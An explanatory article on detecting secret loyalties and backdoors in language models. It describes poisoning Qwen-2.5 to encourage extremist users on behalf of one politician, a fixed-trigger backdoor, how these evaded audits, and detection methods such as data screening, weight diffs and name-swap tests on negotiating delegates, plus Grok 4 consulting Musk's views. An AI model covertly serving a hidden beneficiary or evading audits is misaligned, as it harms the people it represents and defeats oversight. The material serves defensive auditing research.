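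### A planted loyalty that passed its audits

Lamerton and Roger trained the 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen-2.5, an open model, on 60,237 invented conversations. In some, the user had extreme views that would help a certain politician, and the model encouraged the user to act on them. In the rest, the user lacked such views or wanted to help a different politician, and the model refused.

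The researchers then tested the models on 200 new conversations written by an AI model that hadn't written any of the training data. Models of every size encouraged the user in about 70% of them. They did so in at most 2.5% of conversations without the extreme views, and in at most 1% of those about another politician. A 7-billion-parameter version trained without the refusals was much less selective, and encouraged users in 19% of conversations about another politician, mostly where that politician resembled the intended one. A crude loyalty to one car dealer might similarly benefit other dealers like it, which would make the loyalty less valuable to whoever paid for it and easier to notice.

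The auditors used five fixed tests: asking the model about its loyalty, supplying the opening words of a confession for it to continue in its answer, doing the same in a private scratchpad, removing the chat format, and letting it write the user's messages as well as its own. Each test produced 30 replies per model, and the auditors repeated the tests with five levels of prior knowledge.

| What the auditors knew | Replies that revealed the loyalty (150 per model) |
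|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The activation condition | 0% |
| The politician | 3–6% |
| Both the condition and the politician | 5–17% |

Knowing the condition alone did not help, but knowing the beneficiary helped a little. Lamerton and Roger also ran Petri, an AI agent that audits models through long conversations, 20 times per model at each level. It could not reliably tell loyal models from untampered ones until they gave it both facts. The loyal behaviour then appeared in 40–50% of its conversations with the three main models, but the untampered 1.5-billion-parameter model gave loyal-looking replies in 70%. An auditor relying on these replies alone would have flagged the wrong model at that size.

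These samples are small, and finding nothing in 30 replies is compatible with a true rate of up to 11%. The loyalty also worked less reliably outside the kind of conversation the researchers had trained it on. They made three more 7-billion-parameter models by mixing the poisoned data with ordinary conversations, and the loyalty activated in 56–65% of the prepared test conversations. With Petri, which had been given both the condition and the politician, it activated in only 3 of 60. The audits therefore probably missed the loyalty partly because it often failed to activate. A loyalty this unreliable would also fail in many real negotiations, though Lamerton and Roger think a well-resourced attacker with better data could fix this.

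They also trained a fixed-trigger backdoor that made the 7-billion model answer one odd sentence with a declaration of love for the politician. It worked every time after fewer than 900 training examples, whereas the loyalty needed about 60,000 to reach 70%. The researchers attribute the gap to the complexity of the behaviour. The gap is smaller for an attacker who needs secrecy, because at around 1,000 examples the backdoor also fired on up to 21% of prompts without the trigger, and that rate did not fall to 1% until 16,000 examples. One contractor could write 900 dialogues, but a screener would have far more chances to notice something in 60,000.

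### Screening the training data

In the same study, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, rated 100 random conversations from each diluted training set on a scale of 1 (completely fine) to 5 (very concerning).

| Poisoned share of the training set | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, poisoned | Poisoned conversations expected in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 6.25 |
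| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 3.125 |

The last column can be used to estimate how many poisoned conversations the screener missed, a figure Lamerton and Roger do not report. The three samples together should have contained about 22 poisoned conversations and 278 clean ones. The screener gave its top rating to 9 poisoned and 6 clean conversations, so it caught roughly 41% of the poisoned conversations and wrongly flagged about 2% of the clean ones.

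The labelling firm's 10,000 dialogues include 100 that teach a delegate to give in to one dealer. If this screening method worked equally well there, it would flag about 41 of those 100 and 214 of the other 9,900. Only one in six flagged dialogues would be poisoned, but a person could read all 255. In a web corpus of 10 billion documents, the same false-positive rate would produce more than 200 million false alarms. The method therefore suits fine-tuning data much better than pretraining data.

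The estimate rests on only 15 flagged conversations, and the poisoned data in this study was unusually easy to recognise. A conversation that encourages political violence is alarming by itself, but one in which a seller accepts $12,500 for a used car is not, so a developer would have to check for something more specific, such as whether the agent gave up more than it needed to. The developer could also group the dialogues by counterparty, since a hundred generous deals with the same dealer would look odd even if each one seemed reasonable. Even then, finding nothing suspicious in the data would not show that the model is safe, because research on subliminal learning found that harmless-looking data can also pass on traits.

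### Searching inside the model for a trigger

White-box methods use a model's weights or its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which they gave a model the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its training scored answers, then asked four teams to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams succeeded. Lamerton and Roger report that methods using the model's internals could recover the objective, but direct questioning never worked under realistic conditions.

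Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator and gave it 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. The investigator made ten guesses per model and succeeded if any was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It was a black-box tool that used a helper model to write many varied passages for the suspect model to continue. White-box tools helped the investigator with some models and made it worse with others. For the hardest group, which had learned their behaviours from example conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing, no tool added more than 2.1 percentage points. Because every model had a planted behaviour, the scores do not measure how often the investigator would wrongly report one in a model that had none.

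One of the planted behaviours depended on identity, as a tilted delegate's might. The model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this through conversation, and no white-box tool helped. But with a tool that made the model write the user's messages, it succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the investigator knew what to test next. An auditor could have a delegate write the counterparty's messages and see which names come up. This may not work for a narrower loyalty, since Lamerton and Roger's version of the test revealed nothing until they put the politician's name in the prompt.

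Reese and colleagues describe two older approaches to detecting backdoors from the US intelligence programme. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. It is fast but works best on small models when there are others to compare them with. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It takes much more computation and was arguably the programme's most successful method. But large language models have an enormous number of possible inputs, and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. The report concludes that traditional detection is computationally infeasible for these models.

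The programme also found "natural trojans", weaknesses that arise without tampering when a model learns a false shortcut from its data. An auditor who finds a phrase that makes a delegate concede may therefore have found a natural trojan rather than a planted backdoor. Removing a backdoor without damaging the model is still an unsolved problem, according to the report.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for backdoor triggers without trying every possible input. It relies on the finding that backdoored models memorise their poisoned examples especially well. Given only the markers that normally introduce a message, such a model often reproduces fragments of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects the fragments, picks out suspicious strings and ranks them by how they affect the model. A real trigger tends to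 draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output much less varied. Partial or garbled versions of a trigger often work too, so the scanner does not have to recover the exact trigger.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner identified 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner needs access to the model's weights, and Microsoft says it works best when the trigger always produces the same response. It should therefore work better on a delegate that always accepts the first offer than on one that adjusts its concession to the conversation. Memorisation may also be weaker when the trigger is a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched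 Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) reports only weak signs of it in a backdoor built for the study to respond to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter.

### Comparing the model with a clean one

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that requires no knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden part. The auditor then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and scores each one by

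score = sum over layers of ‖suspect's activations − copy's activations‖

A high score means that the suspect processes the prompt in a way the copy never learned. Prompts close to the trigger also score highly, so the auditor does not have to find the trigger itself. The test ranked 518 groups of prompts and measured how near the top the relevant groups came, with 1 being a perfect ranking. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the ranking scored up to 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order.

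Another of their backdoors gave politically slanted answers only if the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. This is closer to a delegate that recognises a particular counterparty making a particular kind of offer. The method did less well here, scoring about 0.63 against 0.31 for a random order. The researchers had also added a few groups close to the triggers because they assumed any large collection would contain them. That assumption may not hold for a small local dealer.

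The company that adapts a model for negotiation usually has the original, and can ask what fine-tuning changed. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compare several ways to do this. The most successful subtracts the original weights from the new ones:

ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(original)

It then finds the directions in which ΔW changes the model's internal signals most, and estimates which words each direction makes more likely in the output. If someone had trained the model to talk about whales, "whale" should rank near the top. In 11 of 12 settings, a word naming the planted behaviour was in the top ten.

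This result is less useful for a delegate than it sounds. The researchers scored the lists by looking for a word they had chosen in advance, but a real auditor wouldn't know which word to look for. A planted concession would probably push up words such as "accept" and "agreed", and so would honest training on negotiations. A related method looks for words that the model has learned to respond to, which might include a dealer's name. But when Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers, the trigger ranked just as high, so an auditor who found the name would still have to test it. The researchers also tried altering their models to avoid detection, and no single detection method withstood every alteration. All the models came from one base with 4 billion parameters. Comparing a delegate with its base also cannot reveal tampering that was already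 in the base, such as a backdoor from planted web text.

Once an auditor has a likely trigger, evidence from inside the model can help confirm it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports on models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Internal features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, and disabling some of these features suppressed the switch.

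Another option is to monitor the delegate while it works. Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*, check whether an agent's actions match its stated reasoning, and whether that reasoning matches the user's request. In one test on database tasks, this cut the attack success rate to 4%, while the other defences they compared left it above 90%. The backdoor in that test made the agent delete records the user had asked it to update, which obviously contradicts the request. The check could miss a delegate that settles for 35 units when 50 were available, because that doesn't contradict a request for just "a good deal".

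### Changing only the counterparty's name

An auditor can look for favouritism by comparing the prices a delegate negotiates, without reading the weights or understanding the model. The auditor gives the delegate the same instructions in every run and has it negotiate with the same simulated counterparty, which is named as the suspected dealer in half the runs and as a comparable dealer in the other half. If only the name differs, an honest delegate should get about the same average price from both.

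The number of runs depends on how much prices vary by chance. Let σ be the standard deviation of the settlements and δ the size of the tilt. The auditor wants an honest delegate to fail only 5% of the time (5% significance) and a tilted one to fail 80% of the time (80% power). The standard approximation for the number of runs with each name is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

In the 100-unit negotiation, assume that σ is 10. Then *n* = 1,568/δ².

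| Tilt | Runs with each name |
|---|---|
| 15 units, every time | 7 |
| 15 units, but the trigger works only 70% of the time | 18 |
| 5 units, every time | 63 |
| 2 units, every time | 392 |

An afternoon of testing would therefore reveal the planted settlement at 35 instead of 50, although with so few runs, an exact calculation would require one or two more. A tilt of 2 units is much harder to find, and it could still be profitable for a dealership chain that sells thousands of cars.

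A difference in price can arise without tampering, because a delegate might reasonably trust a dealer with a good reputation or have picked up an innocent preference from its training data. Testing several comparable names helps distinguish these cases from tampering. A stronger check is to fine-tune the untampered base model on trusted data, run it through the same negotiations, and see whether the gap between the two names is larger in the suspect model. Because this compares two gaps instead of two averages, it needs twice as many runs for each combination of model and name, or 14 for a 15-unit tilt and 784 for a 2-unit tilt.

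Lamerton and Roger ran a similar comparison, replacing their politician with four others. When the auditors also knew the activation condition, the fixed tests revealed a loyalty to the real beneficiary in 18% of replies and appeared to reveal one to the alternatives in 4–8%. When Petri was given only the politician, it found no meaningful difference between the real beneficiary and the alternatives. The auditor of a delegate could have the same problem. If the delegate favours the dealer only when the car is a trade-in, a test that uses private sales won't detect it.

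Swapping names also cannot reveal a general bias, because a delegate that settles low with everyone will treat both dealers alike. Comparing it with other delegates would reveal that bias. Some concessions don't show up in the price, so the auditor should also record whether the delegate disclosed its limit or dropped a demand. A trigger's effect is harder to detect when the delegate often fails without it. If a delegate already leaks its limit in 80% of negotiations and a trigger raises that to 94%, detecting the difference takes about 87 runs with each name. A capable delegate might also recognise the test and bargain honestly until it ends.

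### Searching without a suspect

An auditor with no particular dealer in mind has to search. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every combination of plausible condition and plausible beneficiary. With 100 conditions, 50 beneficiaries and 20 runs for each combination, the total is

100 × 50 × 20 = 100,000 runs

They consider this kind of brute-force search computationally prohibitive even for a moderately broad list, but it may be feasible for a text-only negotiation. If each run cost 10 cents, an invented figure, the search would cost $10,000. That is too much for a tenant, but a company that sells delegates to thousands of tenants could afford it.

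False alarms are a bigger problem. At 5% significance, 5,000 comparisons would produce about 250 apparent tilts in an honest delegate. To keep the chance of any false alarm near 5%, the auditor would have to divide the significance threshold by 5,000. Detecting a 15-unit tilt would then take about 25 runs with each name instead of 7. Detecting a 2-unit tilt would take about 1,380, or nearly 7 million runs across all the combinations.

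Narrowing the list saves far more computation than making each run more efficient. Before a single large settlement, the principal knows who is on the other side, so the search falls to 100 × 1 × 20 = 2,000 runs, although it would miss a hidden beneficiary outside the talks. White-box methods could also suggest which names and conditions to try first, and the swap test could then check whether a suspicious name affects the price. This may be the best use of white-box methods here, but nobody appears to have tried the combination on a negotiating delegate. More runs won't help if the real condition is missing from the list.

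### A preference that outsiders noticed

In July 2025, people outside the AI company xAI noticed that its model Grok 4 consulted the stated views of Elon Musk, the company's founder, before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged the behaviour and said that it was unintended and had emerged from the model's knowledge of who had made it. Grok 4 is the deployed model that Kwon and colleagues cite in their paper on secret loyalties.

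The explanation is plausible, because a model can associate itself with its maker without any secret training. A swap test could not confirm it, though. The test could show that a delegate gives one dealer better prices, but not that the dealer paid for this treatment. An investigator would need other evidence to show that, such as signed records that trace the relevant training examples to a supplier.

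Grok 4 was also easier to catch than a tilted delegate would be. Its users could ask it the same public questions and compare what it did, and looking up one man's opinions is conspicuous. Each principal of a delegate sees only their own negotiation, and a low settlement with one landlord looks like bad luck. A tenants' association could pool its members' results and compare the average settlement for each landlord. Real landlords differ in more than their names, so a poor average would not prove that the delegate was tilted, but the association would know which name to test first.
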